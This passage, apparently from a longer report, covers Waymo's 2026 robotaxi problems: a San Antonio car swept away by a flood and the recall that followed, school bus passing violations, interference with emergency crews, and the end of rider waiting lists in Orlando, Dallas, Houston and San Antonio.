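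Waymo was still trying to recover the car on Tuesday evening, according to FOX 4's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026). The car turned up downstream near Pletz Park. City park police let Waymo onto the trail beside the creek, and the recovery took most of Friday 24 April. Waymo thanked the city's first responders and said it had worked with local emergency teams. The San Antonio Fire Department told the Express-News that it had not taken part in the recovery, which does not necessarily contradict Waymo's statement, since the park police did help.

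Both cars were empty partly by luck. In Phoenix, floodwater had already trapped Waymos with passengers inside, including during a storm in September 2025. Nobody was hurt, but crews towed the cars and Waymo stopped the service for three days. So the company knew about the hazard five months before it opened in San Antonio. A month after the Phoenix storm, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but not floods, as conditions its cars could handle.

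### The defect and the recall

A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect in a vehicle's software. The company usually fixes the defect with a wireless update, without a workshop visit. Waymo said that on higher-speed roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The car could then lose control in the water.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. They used either the fifth or the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver, so the newer sensors did not solve the problem. Traffic Technology Today and The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) list six cities where the affected cars operated, but not Dallas, Houston or Orlando. Waymo defined the recall by software and by whether a car could drive without a human, not by city, so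 it must also have covered the cars in those three cities.

Sources give several dates for the recall because they refer to different steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Waymo restricts when and where all 3,791 cars may drive |
| 24 April | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 30 April | Waymo files the recall, by its own account |
| 1 May | Date that NHTSA gives for Waymo's report |
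| 6 May | Submission date on the published report |
| 11 May | NHTSA acknowledges the recall in a letter |
| 12 May | NHTSA announces the recall to the public |

The 30 April date comes from ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). The version dated 6 May is presumably a revision. Federal rules require a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of deciding that it exists, so Waymo met the deadline with either of the earlier dates.

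According to the recall report, Waymo's own Safety Board, which also approves the removal of safety drivers, decided to issue the recall, though The Next Web credited federal regulators with finding the flaw. The recall was "voluntary" in that NHTSA did not order it.

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. One plausible explanation is that stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. Another driver may not expect it, and rear-end collisions already account for almost half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. Slowing down is also the right response to most water on a road, because most of it is shallow. If the software could not reliably estimate the depth, it may have treated the flood as a large puddle. The failure would then be more in judging the danger than in detecting the water. Yanko Design's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Car Saw the Flood and Drove In Anyway* describes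 it similarly.

#### The interim limits

Waymo's first remedy was to keep the cars away from floods. On 20 April, within hours of the accident, it used weather controls and map changes to further restrict the conditions in which every affected car could drive. Waymo could do this quickly because it only had to tighten the Safety Board's existing conditions on weather and location.

The limits work only if Waymo can predict which roads will flood and when. As Waymo described them, they did not change what a car does if it still reaches a flooded lane.

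The recall did not take the cars off the road either, although CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) later described it as pulling the whole national fleet. Waymo, which was expanding in Houston at the time, said service there would continue without interruption.

#### The final remedy

In May, Waymo was still developing a permanent fix. NHTSA's letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

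Waymo does not appear to have filed the amended report by December, and it has not announced a completion date. According to CultureMap San Antonio, the company said in September that it had updated the software to detect floodwater better and to adjust the car's route. That update may be all or part of the final remedy. Until Waymo files the amended report, outsiders cannot tell whether a car on a fast road will now stop for a flooded lane, which is the behavior the recall concerned.

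### Why depth is hard to judge

A robotaxi can detect water on a road much more easily than it can measure its depth. Lidar pulses hit the water at a shallow angle. Still water reflects most of the light away from the sensor, leaving a hole or a false reflection in the three-dimensional picture. Choppy or muddy water sends some light back, but only from the surface. Radar also reflects off the surface. Cameras cannot see the bottom through brown water, especially at night, when the San Antonio car encountered the flood.

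Human drivers have the same problem. They estimate the water's depth from how far it comes up the wheels of the car in front, or from curbs and signposts. Many also know which dips in the road to avoid, but plenty still make mistakes.

A detailed map can supply the missing measurement, at least in principle. Waymo's lidar maps record the height of the road as well as its position. Software could find the edge of the water, look up the height of the road at that point and treat it as the water level. Then, for any other point on the road:

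depth = water level − mapped height of the road

Suppose the water begins where the map shows the road at 650 feet above sea level, and the road's lowest point is at 648 feet. The water there would be two feet deep, enough to carry away most cars. If the lowest point were at 649.9 feet, the water would be about an inch deep, and the car could drive through slowly.

This should work best for standing water in an underpass. It is less reliable at a low-water crossing, because the surface of a moving creek may slope and the flood may have washed part of the road away. The car also has to see the water's edge. The danger also depends on the water's speed, since a foot of fast water can move a small car that could sit safely in a foot of still water. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software makes a calculation like this.

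A simpler use of the map is to mark the roads that tend to flood and close them to the cars in heavy rain, which seems to be roughly what the interim limits did. Forecasts, rainfall radar, stream gauges and official alerts can all help Waymo decide when to close them. Waymo can't rely only on rain where the car is driving, because a creek can rise from rain that fell miles upstream.

Weather data did not keep Waymo's cars out of floodwater in either of the two best-documented incidents, apparently for different reasons. San Antonio had two flash flood warnings on 20 April, and Waymo kept at least one car running on a road that flooded. It isn't clear whether the warnings came before the car reached the water. In Atlanta a month later, according to Waymo, streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any alert. Better use of alerts might have saved the San Antonio car, but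 the Atlanta car needed software that could recognize deep water and avoid it.

But software that is too cautious about water will block traffic. In early May, a Waymo stalled in water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin while human drivers in the next lane got through easily, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today. If the car stopped out of caution, it made the opposite mistake to the one in San Antonio.

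### How long San Antonio was without rides

Waymo suspended rides across San Antonio on 20 April. The company made the decision itself, because there was not yet a state authorization for Texas to suspend. On 28 April the cars were back on the streets, but only for tests with employees at the wheel. The suspension was by then Waymo's longest known stoppage anywhere. Earlier ones, for floods in Phoenix, protests in Los Angeles and a power outage in San Francisco, had lasted a few days at most.

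On 10 May, Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton, 2026) reported that rides should resume that week, but they did not. According to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026), Waymo had started driving without a human at the wheel again by the time NHTSA announced the recall on 12 May, but was not carrying customers. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) also described the cars as running without riders, and repeated that service should return that week.

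Reports conflict on whether Waymo was carrying riders in San Antonio in late May. Several outlets listed the city among those in Texas where Waymo suspended service for storms on 22 May, which could suggest that rides had briefly resumed there. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) described San Antonio as still paused because of the April flood, but also included a statement from Waymo that rides had resumed in every paused city.

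The local report *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (Karlis, 2026) said on 17 September that pickups had resumed more than four months after the flood. CultureMap San Antonio gave the same account the next day, saying that the interruption had lasted five months and that the cars had been driving themselves around the city without customers for a few weeks. Waymo's statement in May therefore cannot have included San Antonio, or at least not for long.

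Waymo's public rides in San Antonio were suspended for 150 days, from 20 April to 17 September, after running for only 55 days before the flood. When rides resumed, Waymo had a few dozen cars in the city, about as many as in February, and riders still had to join a waiting list. On 14 October, less than four weeks after the restart, Waymo opened the service to everyone, as it announced in *From the road* (2026).

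Waymo has not explained why San Antonio took so much longer than other Texas cities, where the cars had the same software and defect. The city's many low-water crossings are the most likely reason. Houston has flood-prone underpasses, but a car that enters one is more likely to stall in standing water than to end up in a creek. Or Waymo may have wanted to finish its new flood software before it returned to the city where the car was lost. The September update fits that explanation too.

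### The storms of May

The interim limits failed in Atlanta on 20 May, exactly a month after they took effect. More than two inches of rain fell there during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo drove into a flooded intersection and stalled. After about an hour the water went down and a person drove the car away, according to a local television report quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Have To Take A Break In Atlanta* (2026). Waymo said the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of its other cars.

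At least one passenger also rode through floodwater that day. Rachel Knudsen told WSB-TV that her Waymo got past one pool but hit a second without slowing as much as she expected, according to The Washington Times (2026). She did not think the pool was especially deep.

Slashdot's *Waymo Pauses Atlanta Service As Its Robotaxis Keep Driving Into Floods* quotes a TechCrunch report that the April restrictions were apparently not enough to keep the car out of the intersection. Waymo replied that official alerts are one of several signals it uses to prepare for bad weather, and that this flood came before any alert. That explanation is reasonable, but flash floods often arrive before warnings, so a remedy that depends on predicting them will sometimes fail. Waymo also aimed the restrictions at higher-speed roads, so they may not have applied to a city intersection.

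Waymo stopped rides in Atlanta, and on Friday 22 May it also suspended service throughout Texas, including Dallas and Houston, where none of its cars had been caught in a flood. The company cited the forecast and "an abundance of caution", according to ABC13's *Waymo pauses service in Texas due to severe weather concerns*. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in San Antonio amid weather concerns* reported that forecasters expected thunderstorms with large hail in parts of Texas that day and possible flash floods along the Gulf Coast on Saturday.

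Waymo told a Dallas television station that it was making "proactive decisions" and would return once conditions were safe, according to The Dallas Express' *Waymo Suspends Dallas, Austin, Houston Robotaxis After Flood Incidents*. Rides in Atlanta resumed the following week, and Waymo said service also resumed then in the other suspended cities, which did not include Orlando.

| City | Service suspended | Reason | Rides resumed |
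|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | 20 April | Flood swept away a car | By 17 September |
| Dallas | 22 May | Storm forecast | The following week, by Waymo's account |
| Houston | 22 May | Storm forecast | The following week, by Waymo's account |
| Orlando | Not suspended in the May storms | | |

Suspending service across a whole state is a crude precaution, because Dallas and Houston are more than 200 miles apart and often have different weather. It was probably the right decision in May, when Waymo had no permanent fix and its interim limits had just failed. But it makes robotaxis less dependable than human drivers, many of whom keep working through storms. Waymo wrote in October 2025 that riders need reliable transportation most in bad weather. It was referring to winter, but the same is probably true of heavy rain in Texas.

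### Floods in San Francisco after the September update

On Wednesday 18 November 2026, several Waymos could not get through flooded streets during a storm in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service the same day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). The following Monday it stopped the San Francisco service again as a precaution against expected rain and king tides, unusually high tides that can push seawater onto low streets. KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) did not say when service would resume.

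This was two months after Waymo described its improved flood detection in San Antonio. The San Francisco cars presumably had the same update, since Waymo generally develops one Driver for all its cities. The jams are bad for the service, but they don't clearly show whether the fix worked. If the cars stopped at the edge of the water, they did what the San Antonio car should have done, and the remaining problem is that they couldn't turn around. If they drove in and stalled, the defect or a similar one remained.

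### Criticism and Waymo's reply

CleanTechnica, which often writes favorably about Waymo's safety record, made the bluntest criticism, arguing after the Atlanta flood that no decent driver, human or AI, should drive into a flooded street. That standard seems fair for a company that advertises a better driver than a human. Many people do drive into floods, but Waymo's cars have lidar, a detailed map and remote staff to consult, and the San Antonio car had already detected the danger. Waymo has not disclosed whether that car requested guidance from a remote agent before it entered the water.

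The Next Web argued more broadly that fleets of driverless cars fail differently from human drivers and on a scale that the recall system was not designed for. A human driver's misjgment of a flood affects one car, but Waymo's software flaw was in 3,791 cars, any of which could have repeated the mistake on the same night. The shared software also let Waymo restrict all of them within hours, which no regulator can do with human drivers. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk depends on how quickly the company finds a flaw and how well the fix works. Waymo introduced the restrictions quickly, but they did not fully work.

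Texas Public Radio asked how robotaxis affect emergency crews during severe weather. Rescuers may have to check a stranded, empty car for passengers while other people need help. In San Antonio, the fire department at least did not have to handle the recovery.

NHTSA's public response was mild. In late April it had not said whether it would investigate the San Antonio accident. When it announced the recall in May, it had two other open investigations of Waymo, one into a car that struck a child near a school in California and one into cars passing stopped school buses. Its main demand about the floods was for the amended report.

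Waymo called the flooded lanes "an area of improvement" and said it was adding software safeguards, refining how it operates in intense rain and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. It also pointed out that it gives more than half a million rides a week in some of the most challenging driving environments in the country. That record is good evidence that the cars are not dangerous in general, but weaker evidence about floods, because almost all of those rides took place on dry or slightly wet roads. Waymo has not published how many times its cars have encountered deep water or how often they stopped, which the public would need to know to judge the risk.

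## School buses, emergency crews and the response of local officials

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and to stay stopped until the lights go off. By mid-January 2026, about six weeks before Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, the Austin Independent School District had counted 24 illegal passes by Waymo's cars, according to School Transportation News. Federal regulators were still investigating the problem in November. By then they had also told the industry to keep its cars out of the way of police and fire crews.

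### How the cars came to pass stopped buses

The district's evidence is strong because every Austin school bus has cameras. A contractor, BusPatrol, picks out likely violations and sends the video to the district's police. If the police agree, they mail a citation to the car's registered owner, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains. The fine is $300, and School Transportation News reports that only 1% of fined drivers offend again. Waymo's fleet kept offending, although a fleet of more than 100 cars meets far more buses than one driver does. The district's count of Waymo violations later reached 25. Fines for all 25 would have totaled $7,500, a negligible amount for a company of Waymo's size.

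NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus in September. NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a feature designed to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, the company widely introduced a release that changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and move the car forward to clear the path. The first case Waymo linked to the defect was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past the extended stop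 arm.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. Its Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, the cars needed no further update. The company knew of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions.

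This explanation probably does not cover every case. Austin ISD had counted 16 violations by 18 November, and its count began in August, a month before the first event that Waymo attributes to the defect.

### The district's demand

On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that the total had reached 19 violations. Five had come after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Austin ISD's letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

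The five later violations do not prove that the update failed, because the rollout began on 5 November and took almost two weeks. But Waymo had told the district that the updates were in place, so the district had reason to feel misled.

Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating or planned to. Waymo had not stopped. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its recent fixes were enough.

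The district was asking for a lot, since the two periods add up to more than eight hours and include both rush hours. But Waymo wanted parents to rely on a fix it had just installed, and the violations continued.

### The bus on East Oltorf Street

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

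The November fix could not have prevented this incident, because the software had correctly stopped the vehicle and the agent then made the error. The agent was in the United States, so Senator Markey's objection to overseas agents does not apply either.

Five human drivers also passed the same bus. Waymo's cars are far from the only offenders, and School Transportation News describes their 25 violations as small in comparison. However, raw counts are a poor comparison because human drivers cover many more miles. In November the district put Waymo's average at 1.5 violations a week. If about 100 cars in Austin each drove 1,300 miles a week, that was roughly one violation for every 90,000 miles. At that rate, somebody who drives 13,000 miles a year would pass a bus illegally about once every seven years. It is hard to tell whether this is better or worse than average, because the recall report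 leaves out the human rates that Waymo's Safety Board considered.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its school bus investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). The agency can recommend changes but cannot order them. On the same day, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and she had minor injuries. That case is separate from the school bus investigations.

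### Did the recall work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix from an earlier recall was complete. The query will examine whether that fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but NHTSA has not found that the recall failed.

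Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not made its total public. The Austin figures give some idea of it. Austin's school district knew of 16 violations by 18 November 2025 and counted 25 in all, which leaves about nine after the fix. If NHTSA's total includes all 25, it must also include at least eight other incidents after the fix for those to be the majority. These could be from Austin later in the school year, from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

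*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, since the period includes the first months of a new school year. But a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first case in September 2025.

No school district in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio or Orlando appears to have reported a violation. When NHTSA opened the query, the named districts were still Austin, with 19 violations in the figures Reuters used, and Atlanta, with six. This is weak evidence that the cars performed better in the new cities, because Waymo started with only a few dozen cars in each, San Antonio had no public rides for almost five months, and a district without cameras on its buses would miss most violations. The query extends well beyond Austin and, according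 to St-Pierre, covers almost three quarters of Waymo's fleet.

### Ambulances and fire engines

Five days after the four-city launch, a gunman killed three people and wounded 15 others at a bar in downtown Austin. A bystander filmed a Waymo stopped across the road in front of an ambulance. The car inched forward and stopped again for 50 seconds, according to the Dallas Observer's *Do Waymo Robo Taxis Need Way More Regulations?*. An officer then got in and moved it. Waymo said that a customer leaving the area had called the car, and that it began a U-turn to clear the way when it met the emergency crews. Austin officials did not believe the car had significantly delayed the response.

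Dallas had a similar case on 28 May. A gas explosion at The Clyde, an apartment building in the Oak Cliff neighborhood, killed three people and started a fire that needed more than 100 firefighters. Jonathan Banda, a Dallas County deputy constable, found an empty Waymo sideways in a nearby street. His body camera recorded what happened next, and KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo self-driving* (2026) verified the video.

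Banda told the car to go forward and reached in to grab the steering wheel. When a remote assistant came on the speakers, Banda said there was a fire around the corner. The car did not move for another 30 seconds or more, and the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to move the car himself, but the assistant first wanted the name of his agency and his badge number. Banda then drove the car out of the street. The exchange took about three and a half minutes.

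The video shows that an officer at the fatal fire spent three and a half minutes dealing with the empty taxi, but accounts differ on whether the car delayed anyone. Waymo said the car was making a three-point turn to leave, as other cars were doing, and had paused to let traffic by. It also said the street stayed clear while Banda dealt with the car. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* describes the car as partially blocking the fire trucks' route, and quotes Banda as saying that another engine was coming with hoses when he got control of the car. These accounts could both be true, because a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine.

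Banda later said he had not known that Waymo offered any training for first responders, according to Witherite Law Group, an injury law firm that campaigns on the issue. The door would not open with an ordinary handle, so he had to scan a QR code to reach the company. Banda works for a county constable, not for the city police or fire department, so Waymo's sessions may have missed his office. 28 May was also the day Texas began requiring robotaxi companies to file an emergency plan with the state police, but filing a plan does not by itself inform local deputies.

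In both cities, Waymo said the car was turning around to get out of the way. Near an emergency, a car that stops halfway through a turn takes up more of the road than one that has pulled over, though turning around is sensible on an empty street. A human driver can also respond at once when an officer shouts or waves, but Banda's car did not.

### The federal demand of July 2026

On 8 July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The letter, NHTSA (2026), describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", which in vehicle engineering usually means that the design is not good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken.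 He also rejected the idea that emergencies are rare exceptions.

NHTSA said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the companies' solutions. The letter named no company or incident. Shepardson's Reuters report (2026) mentioned the Dallas explosion as background, while Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the clear target. Waymo has by far the largest fleet. A TechCrunch investigation had found at least six cases through March in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo, according to TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference by end of*.

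The demand was strongly worded, but NHTSA at first set no penalty and opened no formal investigation into the issue, though it often opens one for similar concerns. Morrison noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines and even jail, but did not say what a company would face.

Waymo declined to comment to Axios. According to the website Live in the Future, a spokesperson said that its cars encounter active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California alone and behave appropriately in the overwhelming majority of cases. The company also said it had trained more than 35,000 first responders. If the California figure is right, the handful of viral videos show a tiny fraction of these encounters, though a 99.9% success rate would still mean 50 failures a week in that state. "Overwhelming majority" is too vague to tell whether the actual number is higher or lower,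 and Waymo has not published its plan for fixing the problem.

In June, Waymo recalled its software because of how its cars handled freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA, the recall update also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

Morrison sounded more satisfied in a later speech to engineers, *SAE ATS Keynote*, citing "very positive responses" from many developers, including a recall. The recall was probably Zoox's, not Waymo's. Zoox had investigated an incident in which one of its robotaxis came upon an emergency scene, and developed an update to help its cars detect heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*.

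Morrison also said NHTSA was drafting new voluntary guidance on topics including emergency crews and remote assistance. A separate project aims to produce standards for driving competence within a year, as a basis for federal rules. These efforts could eventually give cities firmer assurance than a promise from Waymo, but nothing in them is binding yet.

### Other incidents in the four cities

The most serious crash was in Dallas. Just after 11:30 p.m. on a Friday, evidently 7 August, a human driver hit a man who was crossing the 4500 block of Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk. The impact pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, and he later died in the hospital, according to police quoted in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo was empty and had slowed before the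 collision. Both vehicles stopped.

Nothing in the police account suggests that the Waymo caused the death. The crash would still count as serious in Waymo's safety figures, whoever was at fault. If Waymo soon publishes a rate of serious crashes for Dallas, this one could raise it substantially.

A Waymo ran a red light in Dallas on 9 May. Another driver filmed it creeping into the intersection of Irving Boulevard and Inwood Road and then crossing through traffic, according to Dallas Express' *Waymo Self-Driving Car Red Light Violation Caught On Camera In Dallas* (2026). Other drivers avoided it, and nobody was hurt.

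There is less evidence from San Antonio. An opinion column in Dallas Express mentions a Waymo that reportedly drove the wrong way through a school zone in the area in April, and another that got stuck in traffic on Broadway until police moved it. The column gives no exact date for either incident, so the school zone case in particular is best treated as an allegation.

In Houston, someone filmed a Waymo trying to enter a carpool lane the wrong way. No similar case in Orlando seems to have drawn much attention, but that may only be because nobody filmed one.

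These reports cannot show which city had the most trouble. Austin does have a public dashboard of incidents involving driverless cars. When the Dallas Observer checked it in March, it listed 231 incidents since 2023, nearly a third of which the city classed as safety issues. But that total covers several companies and includes complaints that vary widely in seriousness.

### What officials did

The most visible official response was in Austin, where on 29 April a council committee heard first responders describe their problems with the cars. Council Member Zo Qadri showed a bystander's video from the March shooting. The committee had invited Waymo, but nobody from the company came, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). Staying away was a poor choice, because Waymo depends on cooperation with local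 police and firefighters.

The City of Austin's (2026) agenda also included possible changes to what the city asks of state lawmakers on autonomous vehicles. Because state law preempts local regulation of these vehicles, asking the legislature is the main way for a Texas city to get new rules.

Dallas was more passive. After the Austin shooting, the Dallas Observer asked the city how it would prevent something similar. A spokesperson cited the state's ban on local rules and told the paper to ask the companies. San Antonio officials said their first responders had been trained to handle cars that stop responding or block a scene.

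Cities can do a little more than Dallas's answer suggests. Austin's school bus fines come from a 2015 ordinance that applies to every driver, so the city doesn't need special authority over robotaxis to issue them. Other cities could presumably do the same if their school districts put cameras on the buses. The fines are too small to change Waymo's behavior by themselves, but federal investigators got much of their evidence from the bus videos.

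U.S. Representative Kevin Mullin of California proposed a bill that would hold companies accountable for providing hotlines and training for first responders. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* links the bill to a series of traffic jams that Waymos caused in the San Francisco Bay Area. A hotline that could release a car immediately would have helped Banda, who reached a person but then had to answer questions.

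### Supporters and opponents

Waymo kept some influential supporters. Dallas Mayor Eric Johnson and the San Antonio chamber of commerce had endorsed the launch, and Dallas council member Laura Cadena had told FOX 4 beforehand that the cars gave residents another way to be connected. Jonathan Adkins, who runs the Governors Highway Safety Association, said autonomous cars could bring "tremendous safety and mobility benefits" in the association's announcement of its joint training course with Waymo. Even Morrison, whose letter was critical, wrote that the technology could help disabled Americans. Lighthouse Central Florida, a sight-loss group, had worked with Waymo before the Orlando launch.

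Injury lawyers have been among the most outspoken critics. Amy Witherite, the founder of Witherite Law Group, told Axios that Waymo calls every bad night an isolated incident, but at some point a pattern becomes "a track record". Injury lawyers have a financial interest in the subject, though the school bus videos support her point about a pattern. Tray Gober, an injury lawyer in Austin, expected self-driving cars to reduce crashes eventually but said "these vehicles are not ready".

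Gober seems too pessimistic about crashes, since Waymo's cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin. Gober's objection is stronger for school buses and emergency scenes, for which Waymo has not published comparable figures. Judging by the poll Ardary reported, Texans as a whole may be somewhere in between.

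## From invited riders to everyone, April to December 2026

Waymo ended the waiting list in Orlando on 15 April 2026, seven weeks after its first public rides there. It opened to everyone in Dallas on 4 August, Houston on 20 August and San Antonio on 14 October. This fulfilled Waymo's promise at the launch to open to everyone in all four cities "later this year".

| City | Open to all | Days after launch | Riders from the interest list by then | Average new riders a day |
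|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando | 15 April | 50 | More than 60,000 | 1,200 |
| Dallas | 4 August | 161 | Nearly 150,000 | 930 |
| Houston | 20 August | 177 | More than 100,000 | 565 |
| San Antonio | 14 October | 232 | No separate figure | |

The Orlando count comes from a report by the local television station WKMG, *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026). Waymo itself gave the Dallas and Houston counts. It dated the Houston announcement 20 August, and Taylor's local story, *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to anyone with the app in Houston* (2026), appeared the next day.

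Waymo reported San Antonio's riders only as part of a combined "hundreds of thousands" with San Diego and Tampa, which opened to everyone on the same day. San Antonio probably accounted for the smaller part of that total. Because of the flood, Waymo carried the public there on only about 82 of the 232 days, and even at Orlando's pace it would have carried fewer than 100,000 people in that time.

### Who counts as a rider

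These figures count people rather than trips, so somebody who took a Waymo to work every day for three months counts the same as somebody who tried it once. The figures also leave out everyone who was still waiting for an invitation, which makes them a poor measure of demand.

These people may not all have taken a ride. FOX 4's *Waymo autonomous rides now open to public in Dallas as waitlist ends* describes the Dallas total as people who rode during the invitation-only phase. Waymo says it "welcomed" riders from its interest list, which could also include people who were invited but never rode.

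If each new Orlando rider took just one trip, 1,200 trips a day would have kept about 63 cars busy at Waymo's February average of 19 rides per car per day. Repeat trips would have required more. Waymo seems to have started with a few dozen cars in each city, so either it added cars within weeks or the count of new riders includes companions or unused invitations.

### Why Orlando opened first and San Antonio last

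Waymo has not explained the order, but the simplest inference is that it came down to timing. Orlando opened to everyone five days before the second San Antonio flood. A company that might have to stop service at short notice would have good reason to delay a general opening. Waymo did stop service across Texas in May, while Orlando kept running.

Orlando probably also benefited from Miami. Waymo opened the two Florida cities to everyone on the same day and reported more than 150,000 riders between them, of whom about 90,000 must have been in Miami. It could prepare one announcement for the whole state. Waymo had also been admitting the public in Miami since January, which gave it an extra month of public rides in Florida's traffic and rain.

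The soccer World Cup may have delayed Waymo's opening to everyone in Dallas and Houston. The tournament ran from 11 June to 19 July, with matches in both areas, and a waiting list would have protected Waymo from a rush of visitors that it did not have enough cars to serve. Waymo ended the Dallas list 16 days after the final, which fits this explanation but is only circumstantial evidence for it.

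The number of riders explains less. Dallas had more than twice as many riders at its general opening as Orlando did, so Waymo was evidently not waiting for a fixed total. It probably cares more about how many cars it has relative to expected demand, which it has not published for any of the four cities.

Houston opened to everyone 16 days after Dallas, a gap too short to need much explanation. Its first service area was half the size of Dallas's, and Waymo admitted riders there more slowly. San Antonio opened last because of the flood. Excluding the 150-day pause, it took 82 days to go from first riders to general access, longer than Orlando but about half as long as Dallas.

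### Larger service areas

Orlando's service area has doubled since April, when WKMG reported it as 60 square miles. Attractions Magazine reported that Waymo added 53 square miles on 27 October, bringing the total to 120. That implies the area was 67 square miles before that day, so Waymo had probably expanded it slightly between April and October.

In October, Waymo expanded mostly to the east and around downtown, which the first service area had not fully covered. Riders could now reach the Orlando Science Center, the Dr. Phillips Center for the Performing Arts and City Hall. WFTV's *Waymo completes test runs at Orlando International Airport* (2026) lists College Park, Lake Como, Belle Isle and Pine Castle among the new neighborhoods. These are mainly residential, so the expansion helped residents more than tourists.

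The service area is now larger than the city of Orlando itself, although part of it is in other municipalities, such as Belle Isle.

Some complaints about the cars' driving surfaced as the service grew. Attractions Magazine mentions social media posts about problems near Universal Orlando on a Halloween event night, and another post that appeared to show a Waymo entering an intersection before the light turned green. The magazine's editor, Dani Meyering, also saw one waiting at a red light nearly two car lengths past the stop line. Waymo had not responded to the magazine's request for comment by publication. A few sightings from a busy district are weak evidence of how often the cars make such mistakes.

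The current size of the Texas service areas is less clear. Waymo gave no square mileage in its announcements for Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, and the last measured figures are from February.

Houston's service area has almost certainly grown. It was originally in the northwestern quadrant of the I-610 loop, but Waymo says that many visitors used its cars to get to and from World Cup games at Reliant Stadium, near the loop's southern edge. Waymo must have extended the area southward by early summer, unless those passengers rode only part of the way and took a train or walked the rest.

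### Freeways

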